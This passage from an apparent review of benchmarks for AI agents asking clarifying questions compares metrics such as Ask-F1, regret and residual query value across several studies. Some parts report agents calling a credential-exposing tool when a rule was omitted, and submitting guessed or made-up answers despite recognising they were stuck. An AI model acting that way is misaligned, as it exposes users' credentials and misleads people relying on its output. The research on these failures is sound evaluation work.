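Without questions, every model did worse with two pieces missing than with one. With questions, four of the five did better with two missing. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user has more to contribute when more is missing. That would explain a larger gain from asking, but not a higher final score. Perhaps agents are more willing to ask when two pieces are missing because the request is more obviously incomplete. The two groups also contain different tasks. The percentages fit 38 variants with one piece missing and 62 with two, each made from a separate task, and the 62 may be easier once the agent has the answers.

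The kind of missing information also made a large difference. On MCP-Atlas, the models solved 75% to 92% of the variants that lacked a piece of context, such as the meaning of a term, but only 31% to 37% of those that lacked a constraint. The context figures are rough because they come from only 12 variants.

### Three failures in a row

Three runs are too few to show that an agent cannot succeed without a detail. If an agent solves a variant in 30% of its attempts, the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.7³ = 0.343, so about a third of such variants would get the outcome-critical label (or the new-task label, if the agent failed in the right way). Getting that chance below 5% would take nine runs. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, the chance of three straight failures is 0.9³ = 0.729. The benign label has the same weakness, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time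 has a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

These mistakes also make asking look more helpful than it is. If the 30% variant gets the label after three unlucky runs and the same agent tries three more times, it has a 66% chance of at least one success without asking anything. Someone comparing the two sets of runs could mistake this chance improvement for the effect of a new condition, such as being able to ask.

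Whether a missing detail counts as outcome-critical also depends on the agent. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical code repairs without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. The other models could often work out from the code a detail that GPT-5.2 needed to be given. One likely explanation is that the labels came from GPT-5.2's own runs.

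Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the missing detail. On the 40 outcome-critical variants from TheAgentCompany, the models succeeded only 45% to 63% of the time with full information. Many of those variants therefore come from tasks that the model would have failed anyway, and the chance to ask raised success to just 15% to 20%. The MCP-Atlas labels are more reliable in this respect, because the models solved 88% to 100% of the outcome-critical tasks with full information. They solved 8% to 14% with pieces missing and 52% to 76% when they could ask. Pu and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall partly to early mistakes that cause further failures once work has begun.

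### What a question is worth

Pu and colleagues also calculate *gain per question*, which is the rise in an agent's score, in percentage points, when it can ask questions, divided by the total number of questions it asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both solved 32 more of the 100 MCP-Atlas variants when they could ask. Sonnet asked 186 questions, a gain of 0.17 points per question, while GPT-5.2 asked about 480, a gain of 0.07.

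Gain per question distinguishes a model that chooses its questions well from one that asks about everything, but it depends on the size of the test. If researchers doubled the number of variants, a model would ask roughly twice as many questions for the same rise in percentage points, so its gain per question would halve. The figures therefore can't be compared between tests of different sizes.

They are also unreliable for agents that ask few questions. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest figure for solved tasks, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, where its success rate rose by 4.8 points, or about four variants. Chance could easily produce a change of that size. On the code repairs, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions, yet its average checkpoint score was 7.0 points higher when it was allowed to ask. That rise can only have come from chance or from the changed instructions, which warned the agent that critical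 information might be missing.

Later questions may also add less than the average question does. When told that the user was very busy, Sonnet asked 124 questions on MCP-Atlas and its checkpoint score rose by 16.7 points. When told that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and the score rose by 25.6 points. The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each, less than half the average gain per question for the busy user.

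### Goals, context and constraints

Huang, Li and colleagues compare kinds of information rather than rating single details. AM-Bench has 48 tasks, each in seven conditions. One condition gives full information, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses (a harness is the program that gives a model its tools and controls what it reads). Each of the 20 model-harness pairs did every task three times in each condition, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

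*Completion* means the agent produced the required result through the required steps. *Compliance* means it followed every rule in the full version of the task, and *success* requires both. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate of how often they would have succeeded with answers. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Condition | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
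|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

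Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, an unclear goal cut completion by 57.2 points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points and added the most computation, about 66,600 extra tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, probably because agents searched through several sources.

Completion depends on the agent's procedure as well as its output. In one run on a web traffic report, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed the output checks, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had opened a preview dashboard and had not called the tool that lists the available tools. Vague requests can leave out instructions about procedure. In a sales task, for instance, the versions with unclear context omit the full request's instruction to start by listing the tools. Some of the fall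 in completion may therefore come from skipped steps rather than worse results.

To estimate what answers would have added, Huang, Li and colleagues use the full-information runs. If an agent asked for information or permission during a run, they replace the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with full information. If it didn't ask, they keep the original result. Let C be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F be the success rate of the matching full-information runs. Then

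estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F

and the estimated gain is the average of this figure minus the average of J. Suppose an agent asks what the goal is and fails, but succeeded in two of its three full-information runs. Its result changes from 0 to 2/3. If it asked and succeeded anyway, its result drops from 1 to 2/3. A failed run without a question stays at 0.

The estimate raises success from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2% for missing constraints. The gain for constraints is small because agents asked in only 4.9% of runs. When they did ask, the estimated success rate was 64.8%, and if they had asked in every run, the formula would give the full-information rate of 76.5%. Because the formula estimates how much the agents' present questions could achieve, it gives even a vital detail a low value if agents don't ask about it.

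The estimate is also generous to agents that do ask. The formula treats any request for task information as restoring everything that was missing, so an agent that asks only where to save a file is also credited with learning which data it must not open. The formula also ignores any rules the agent broke before asking and the burden of the exchange. Huang, Li and colleagues state these assumptions. Their method prevents a simulated user's habits from affecting the comparison, but it cannot show that agents would have received or used the answers.

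### Breaking a rule nobody stated

When a request leaves out constraints, agents lose marks for breaking rules they had no way of knowing. One AM-Bench task is to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The full request forbids tools that expose credentials or protected profiles. One such tool fetches a "validation packet", and its description includes a warning that it exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. The missing-constraints version omits the ban and the warning, and includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction and fetches the packet fails on compliance.

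That is hard to defend as a judgement of the agent, because it did what the request invited it to do, using a tool whose new description gave no hint of danger. For one pairing of model and harness, the share of runs that called a restricted tool rose from 0.7% with full information to 99.3% with the constraints missing. The fall in compliance is not purely the effect of missing information, because the test also adds encouragement when it removes the ban.

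When constraints were missing, 4.7% of runs kept to the hidden rules, but none of those runs finished the task. Their compliance is not evidence of better judgement, because an agent could score well on compliance by giving up early. All 20 pairings had a success rate of zero, so this condition can't be used to tell which is best.

These violations are still worth recording because the user's credentials are exposed whether or not the agent is to blame, and someone deciding how much access to give an agent needs to know how often that happens when a request omits a rule. A competent assistant would also follow some rules without being told. Most people would hesitate before opening a file marked as private payroll data, even if nobody had forbidden it. But AM-Bench removed the markings along with the rule.

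A fairer benchmark would report the damage for every run but penalize the agent only if something it had seen gave it reason to stop or ask. The ambiguous version of the meeting task comes closer. It forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" but describes the packet as something used to complete the submission. The agent therefore has reason to doubt whether the rule covers the packet, and it could ask. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents complied in 46.6% of runs and asked in 5.8%. The low rate of asking is a more reasonable basis for criticizing the agents than the zero under missing constraints.

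### Facts that change the best plan

In its Ask2Decide benchmark, *From Questions to Decisions* (November 2026) rates facts without running an agent, so the ratings don't depend on an agent's bad luck, weak planning or lucky guesses. The benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and scheduling machines. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a language model in the main tests, knows what has changed that day and answers only questions about specific things. For example, the operator answers "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but gives no information in response to "Any other constraints?"

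Because each task is a mathematical optimization problem, a solver can find the best plan with or without any given fact. The loss of a plan is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best, up to 1. The value of a fact is its *regret*:

regret = min over all plans x of max{loss of x without the fact, loss of x with the fact}

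The solver looks for the safest plan for someone who doesn't know whether the fact holds, and the regret is that plan's loss in the worse case. Suppose the cheapest delivery plan costs $100 if a driver can return at any time and $120 if the driver must return by 10:00. A plan that ignores the deadline may turn out to be impossible, which counts as a loss of 1. The $120 plan always works but costs 20% too much if there is no deadline, so it is the safest choice and the regret is 0.2. If the cheapest plan already gets the driver back by 10:00, the regret is 0 and there is no need to ask about the deadline.

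A fact can make the best possible outcome worse without changing the best choice, in which case its regret is zero. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so learning the price doesn't help anyone choose. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, and its regret is 0.093. A benchmark that rated facts by their effect on profit would give credit for asking about either price.

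The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The fact that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret rises from 0 to 0.141 once the agent knows the rest. A fixed importance level like IN3's cannot reflect this, because it stays the same whatever the user has already said.

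The benchmark also has *twins*. A twin has the same form as a fact that matters but concerns another object and has no regret. For example, a twin might be that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, when the best plan is the same with or without that deadline. An agent that asks about everything will uncover relevant facts and twins equally often, but one that works out what its plan depends on should uncover relevant facts more often than twins.

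| Model | Relevant facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | Relevant facts, 17 large tasks | Twins, 17 large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |

These three models uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins before submitting a first plan. A fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions and uncovered 3% and 0%. On the 17 large tasks that the solver could fully solve, the small preference for relevant facts disappeared, although GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on each. The margins of error are wide. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals are 42% to 63% for relevant facts and 30% to 53% for twins. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because both figures come from the same tasks, but the results are only weak evidence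 that the models choose questions skillfully.

When the models had to ask for missing facts, their first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact from the start. GPT-6.1 Sol had an average loss of 0.60 when it had to ask and 0.03 when it didn't, so its difficulty was clearly in finding out the facts rather than in planning.

The comparison with twins is somewhat unfair to the agents, though. The solver usually rates a fact by comparing its true value with the one in the records, but the agent doesn't know the true value until it asks. Vehicle 2's return time didn't matter because it was 10:40, but a 9:00 return might have changed the whole plan, so asking about it could have been sensible. An agent can draft a plan and check which vehicle has little time to spare, but it can't tell in advance which of two plausible changes has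 happened. Even an ideal agent would probably uncover some twins, and the benchmark doesn't estimate how many.

Regret also doesn't account for probability. A road closure that happens once a year can have the same regret as a delay that happens every morning, but an agent with a limited number of questions should ask about the delay first. Rao and Daumé III's formula handles this better because it weights each possible answer by its probability, but it needs estimates of those probabilities.

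### The difference that asking makes

Few everyday requests come with a solver that can find the best plan. *CLEAT* instead defines the value of a question by its effect on the agent's own results. Suppose an agent must choose between two flights by the same airline that arrive at different times. If it asks which airline the user prefers, it learns something about the user that doesn't help it choose. Asking when the user has to arrive can settle the choice.

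The *residual query value* of asking about a detail z at a point h in the conversation is

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where Q is the agent's expected score if it first asks about z, and V is its expected score if it carries on as usual. Any cost that the benchmark sets for a question counts against the score. To estimate the value, *CLEAT* runs the agent several times from the same point with the same hidden user goal, in some runs with the question and in others without it, and takes the difference between the average scores.

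*Information gain* measures something else, namely how much an answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants:

IG(h, z) = H(G | h) − E[H(G | h, Y)]

Here G is the user's goal, Y is the answer about z, H is entropy (a measure of uncertainty, in bits) and E is the average over possible answers. An appendix to *CLEAT* gives an example that fits the flights. Suppose the user's favourite airline is equally likely to be any of eight, and the user is equally likely to need the morning or the evening arrival. Learning the airline gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits and learning the arrival time gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. But knowing the airline leaves the agent with a 50% chance of picking the right flight, while knowing the arrival time raises it to 100%. The residual query values are 0 and 0.5, so asking about the airline doesn't help the agent choose, even though the answer gives three times as much information.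 Decision theorists have known since Ronald Howard's work in 1966 that the amount of information in an answer differs from its value for a decision.

Information gain is still a useful guide when most of what the user wants affects the result. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of a customer service agent. Calculating information gain exactly would require considering every goal the user might have, so they instead rewarded the model when a question and its answer increased the probability it assigned to a written statement of the user's true goal. The larger the increase, the larger the reward. Across five agents, the trained model raised the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per conversation. In a separate comparison, success averaged 15.4% without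 questions and 17.8% with the trained model, but fell to 13.2% when the researchers instead rewarded questions that a model judge rated as good.

That last result counts against relying on a judge's opinion of the questions, since questions the judge liked made the agent worse. Information gain may have succeeded partly because the test's written goals describe what the customer wants done, so they probably contain few irrelevant details, such as a favourite airline. With a broader description of the user, the same reward could favour questions that reveal a lot about the user but don't affect what the agent should do.

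*CLEAT* compares the two measures by using each to choose which questions to explore during training. Guidance by residual query value gave the best average score in all six settings. Guidance by information gain beat no guidance in four of them, but lowered the score by 3.34 points in airline customer service and 2.00 points in telecom. Informative questions may have used up turns that the agent needed for the task. Both drops are about as large as the usual variation between repeated runs in those settings, so the consistent lead of residual query value across all six settings is better evidence than either drop.

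Residual query value depends on the agent as well as the detail. If an agent asks for the user's arrival time and then ignores it, the question has a value of 0. An agent that would soon have asked about the arrival time anyway also gains almost nothing from a prompt to ask, so an essential detail can have a value near 0 for a very good agent as well as a very bad one. The values change as the agent improves, so *CLEAT* has to keep measuring them during training. They work well for teaching one agent when to ask, but a benchmark that compares many agents needs a rating that stays the same for all of them, such as an annotator's level or a solver's regret.

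## Asking enough without asking too much

An assistant can collect every missing detail by asking about everything, however a benchmark rates those details. If it answers the yoga request with forty questions about the city, price, parking, mats and music, it will probably obtain every detail on record and score 100% for recall, but answering them all could take the user longer than finding a class.

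Scoring only the final result creates the opposite problem, because a correct result gets the same score whether the agent guessed or checked with the user. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a lucky guess by Qwen 3 Coder, an open-weight programming model. The model was given a shortened report of a fault in how some software handled two-digit years, with nobody available to answer questions. It recalled some internet standards, assumed that the existing cut-off year was wrong and wrote a fix that turned out to be correct.

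### Blockers in code and databases

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is designed to penalize both habits. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, released the benchmark in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks are code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent answers by writing a database query in SQL.

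Annotators put three to five *blockers* into each task, for a total of 1,131. A blocker is a gap or conflict that prevents a correct solution. Missing information makes up 42% of them, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", a region that users define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for northern California school statistics that names southern schools.

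Every blocker must meet seven criteria. It must be realistic, grounded in the existing task, and serious enough that ignoring it would make the solution wrong. It must have a single exact resolution, which can't appear in any file, test or database that the agent can open. The agent must be unable to guess the resolution, which rules out common defaults such as port 8080. Resolving one blocker must not reveal the answer to another.

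Trinh and colleagues then ran models on each task and kept it only if it met two conditions. The reference models could pass no more than 5% of the time when they had no way to ask, and at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time when given every resolution. Lucky guesses therefore contribute little to the scores. But these rules also exclude the many everyday gaps that a good assistant should fill with a sensible default. And because every task has at least three blockers, the benchmark can't show whether an agent asks unnecessary questions when a request is already complete.

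Many blockers appear only after the agent has started work. For example, an agent asked for "overcrowded" schools must open the database to discover that nothing in it defines or records overcrowding. To confirm this, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the asking tool but no access to the databases. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The fall was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself.

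### A colleague with one stock reply

Agents ask questions through a tool called ask_human. The tool uses Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to compare each question with stored descriptions of the blockers and sample questions about them. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored resolution. If the question is too broad or doesn't target a blocker, it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers two blockers gets an answer about only one.

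The fixed reply makes every exchange easy to score and repeat, but a human colleague would be more forgiving. An agent could carry on with confidence if a colleague told it that either of two formats was fine. When it is told instead that its question is irrelevant, it doesn't know whether it can choose freely or whether it phrased the question badly.

The tool also makes mistakes. When Trinh and colleagues compared it with human labels, it had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it rejected about 9% of the questions it should have answered. They say they favored precision because rejecting valid questions does more damage than accepting irrelevant ones, but that is a reason to favor recall. An agent must get every resolution to pass a task. If it asks one good question about each of four blockers, the chance that the tool accepts all four is 0.91⁴, or 69%. The agent can rephrase a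 rejected question, but the rejection still lowers the agent's precision score. To limit the problem, the researchers added sample questions to weak tasks until the tool's recall on each was at least 85%.

### Ask-F1

The benchmark combines question precision and blocker recall in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a task with five blockers and an agent that asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then

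2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.128 / 0.88 = 14.5%

An ordinary average would have given 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%. An agent that asks one good question and then stops scores 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asked 50, although it leaves four blockers unresolved instead of one.

The table gives the April results as percentages. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs was correct.

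| Task and model | Solved, full information | Solved, can ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Databases: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Databases: GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Databases: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
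| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |

The agents did badly even though they had been told that a knowledgeable person was available and to ask about anything they couldn't resolve. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models lacked judgement rather than ability. That is convincing for the database tasks, where all four models solved at least 86% with full information. It is less convincing for the software tasks, because three of the four models failed about a third of them even with full information.

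Agents must resolve every blocker to solve a task, so moderate recall also leads to low success. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four 14% of the time, or at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.3% of the database tasks, close to this rough estimate. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, which solved 17.3%. It probably either asked most of its useful questions in certain tasks or guessed some of the answers.

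### How the scores add up

Researchers can calculate one Ask-F1 for a whole set of tasks by averaging each task's score or, as iPrefBench does, by pooling the counts from all tasks and calculating the score from the totals. The two methods can give very different scores when an agent asks nothing on some tasks and many questions on others.

The published figures are consistent with pooling. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.5 questions, and 54.3% of them were relevant, which works out to 2.44 relevant questions per task. It resolved 61.2% of an average of 3.99 blockers, which is also 2.44 per task. The numbers of relevant questions and resolved blockers agree to within rounding in all eight rows, which also suggests that agents seldom got credit for asking about the same blocker twice.

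In the paper's first version, the Ask-F1 scores for software did not equal the harmonic mean of the recall and precision listed beside them. The revised table corrects this, but the surrounding text still has older figures. The text gives average Ask-F1 scores of 40.5% for databases and 37.4% for software, while the table's rows average 39.1% and about 35%. It gives the best success rates with the asking tool as 38% and 12%, while the table has 39.3% and 9.4%. The table is therefore the better source to quote.

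### Models released since mid-2026

The April results are out of date. In early December 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed many newer models, and the best of them scored about twice as high as the best spring models.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.00 |
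| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67 |

The leaderboard's column of scores has no label, but it almost certainly shows the percentage of tasks solved with the asking tool. Most of the scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239), which would be a coincidence if they were Ask-F1 scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 on the leaderboard and 24 in the paper, while GPT-5.4 scores almost the same in both, so something in the set-up or the runs probably changed. It is therefore safer to compare newer models with older models' leaderboard scores than with their scores in the April table.

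The leading models now solve almost as large a share of tasks by asking for missing information as the April models did with full information, though GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5. The list omits precision for the new models. A high success rate on HiL-Bench requires high recall, but an agent could reach it by asking four good questions per task or by asking forty. Ask-F1 is designed to distinguish between these cases.

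### The price of a wasted question

Ask-F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall. The consequence is easier to see in terms of counts. Let H be the number of questions that resolve a new blocker, M the number of missed blockers and W the number of wasted questions. Then

Ask-F1 = 2H / (2H + M + W)

so one wasted question lowers the score exactly as much as one missed blocker. This is hard to accept as a general rule. In HiL-Bench a missed blocker ruins the whole task, whereas a wasted question costs the user a few seconds.

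Trinh and colleagues don't directly defend the equal weights. The closest they come is arguing that "asking too much is just as costly as not asking enough", because an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. They add that recall already determines whether the agent can pass, so precision is needed to keep the collaboration practical. The fifty-question example is a good reason to penalize wasted questions, but it doesn't show how large the penalty should be, since two or three wasted questions wouldn't make an agent slower than manual work.

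The formula also gives lower-scoring agents a lower threshold for asking, even though the user's time is worth the same whichever agent asks. One more question raises an agent's expected score if its chance of resolving a new blocker is greater than half the agent's current Ask-F1. To raise its score, an agent at 57.5% should ask if the chance is above 29%, while one at 4% should ask if it is above 2%.

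The researchers also trained a model to ask questions. It received +0.3 for a question that targeted a blocker and −0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated, plus a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Counting only the question rewards, asking raises the expected reward when the chance of targeting a blocker is above 25%. In a task with four blockers, each new one found also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the threshold to about 15%.

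A general version of the formula lets the designer choose the weights:

Fβ = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is Ask-F1. With β = 2, a missed blocker counts four times as much as a wasted question. The choice of β changes the software ranking but not the database ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most software tasks but has the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models. With β = 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro still leads with 38.0%, but Claude moves up to second with 32.5%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 29.9% and GPT-5.3-Codex with 26.6%. Since the right weight depends on how busy the user is and how serious a mistake would be, separate figures for recall and precision are more useful than any one combination.

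Other benchmarks account for questions differently. LHAW divides the gain in success by the number of questions, and iPrefBench reports precision as a separate metric. ClarEval counts the turns an assistant takes to clarify a request, which is a better measure of interruption, since a user who gets four questions in one message has to stop work only once. HiL-Bench discourages combining questions in this way because its tool resolves at most one blocker at a time. However, a count of turns doesn't distinguish useful questions from useless ones, and an assistant that never asks has the lowest count, so the count is meaningful only alongside a measure of what the assistant learned.

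Some missed details also do more harm than others. UnderSpecBench separates safe success from two kinds of harmful guess, acting on the wrong target and acting too broadly. If a user asks an agent to delete the old backup of a sales database, one agent might delete the backup of a different database, while another might delete the right backup along with every other file in the folder. A pass-or-fail test would group both with an agent that gave up and deleted nothing. A user deciding whether to let an agent guess needs to know which of these failures to expect.

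### Detecting the gap, asking, and using the answer

An agent that fails a HiL-Bench task may not have noticed the missing details, or may have asked badly or mishandled the reply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues test these steps separately in Ambig-SWE. They took 500 well-specified software issues from SWE-Bench Verified and had GPT-4o write a summary of each that was too vague to solve the issue from. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full issue, hints from the developers and the locations of the files to change.

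For the detection test, the agent received either the full issue or the summary, and the researchers recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. A program that always asks would score only about 50%, unlike on IN3. The instructions came in three strengths. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said its success depended on having all the details. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions and also the average number of questions in a separate experiment where the agents had to ask.

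| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong | Questions when required to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 74 | 89 | 4.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 | 84 | 76 | 3.80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54 | 57 | 63 | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69 | 57 | 51 | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 47 | 52 | 2.61 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.02 |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions helped Claude Sonnet 4, which then failed to ask about 18% of the vague issues and asked needlessly about only 3% of the complete ones. It made Llama 3.1 ask about almost everything, including 93% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three instructions. These models are old, but the results show that a prompt can change how often a model asks without improving its choice of when to ask.

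An agent could have scored well by asking whenever the text was short, because the full issues contained code and error messages that the summaries left out. This should have made the test easy, so the failures are more striking, but a high score is also weaker evidence of good judgement. The three-turn limit also excludes gaps that an agent can only discover later, which HiL-Bench focuses on.

To score the questions, Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much the answers changed what the agent knew. They turned the summary, and then everything the agent knew after the exchange, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The score was

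information gained = 1 − cos(before, after)

which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Qwen 3 Coder gained 0.179 from six questions and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.171 from four. Claude read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there, while Qwen asked immediately, sometimes about things the code would have told it. Llama 3.1 gained 0.101 from vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. Like the information gain in *CLEAT*, this score doesn't depend on whether the information helps with the task. A long and irrelevant reply could raise it too.

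In the last step, the researchers told the agents that they had to ask the user for hidden details. Qwen 3 Coder needed an extra phase in which it could only ask questions. All six models solved more issues than they did from the summaries alone, with relative gains of up to 74%. A gain of that size would raise a success rate of 20% to about 35%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

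The better models could therefore use answers well when they were made to ask. This, along with the large drop in HiL-Bench, where agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask, suggests that this decision was the main weakness of models from this period. The comparison is loose because the user in Ambig-SWE gives any relevant information it has, and an agent may fix a fault without learning every missing detail, whereas an agent fails in HiL-Bench if it misses one.

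### Why models seldom ask

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy et al., 2024) conjectures that chatbots handle vague requests badly because the people who rate their replies in training see only a single turn. A confident answer can look helpful immediately, but a clarifying question's benefit shows only after the user replies, so if raters never see the rest of the conversation, the model learns to answer instead of asking.

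Zhang and Choi (2025) tested a closely related idea in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They rated replies by how well simulated later turns went. Models trained on these ratings were better at finding the answer each user wanted than models trained on ratings of the reply alone. This result supports the conjecture for ambiguous factual questions but doesn't show how much single-turn ratings contributed to the habits of commercial models, whose training differs in many other ways.

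The training experiment in *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) also shows that rewards matter. Using the reward of +0.3 and −0.1, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 120 tasks in one domain, either databases or software, and tested it on 30 other tasks in each. Training on the same domain raised Ask-F1 from 18% to 46% on databases and from 4% to 21% on software. The share of tasks solved rose from 11% to 24% on databases and from 1% to 7% on software. Training on the other domain also helped, raising Ask-F1 to 30% on databases and 12% on software.

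Trinh and colleagues conclude from this transfer between domains that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it couldn't resolve. A simpler explanation is that it learned to ask more questions. Almost any extra questions would help a model that starts with an Ask-F1 of 4%, and every test task had at least three blockers to find. Adding tasks with no missing details would help tell these explanations apart, because a model that had only learned to ask more would ask questions there too. The test was also small, and solving 7% of the 30 software tasks means solving about two.

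The software around a model can also discourage questions. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran HiL-Bench tasks on commercial coding agents and found that some strongly discourage or even prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code. With default settings, Anthropic's Claude Code solved 3% of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex solved 7%. After the researchers added a second tool for asking questions and firmer instructions, Codex solved 53% when told that it would fail if it didn't ask, but Claude Code solved at most 15%.

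Claude Code responded better when the researchers stopped allowing it to infer answers from the code and told it that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". This rule suits HiL-Bench, whose criteria guarantee that the code never contains the answer. In an ordinary project, it would make the agent ask about things it could have looked up, so part of the gain may come from fitting the instructions to the benchmark.

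Some models may notice a gap and still not act on it. Trinh and colleagues looked at database runs where Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made up information. In 8 of the 20 such runs where it had a tool for asking for help, Claude recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer instead of asking. This is a small sample. The same thing happened in 9 of 20 runs (45%) without the tool, but those are weaker evidence because Claude had nobody to ask.

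## Inferring a detail instead of asking for it

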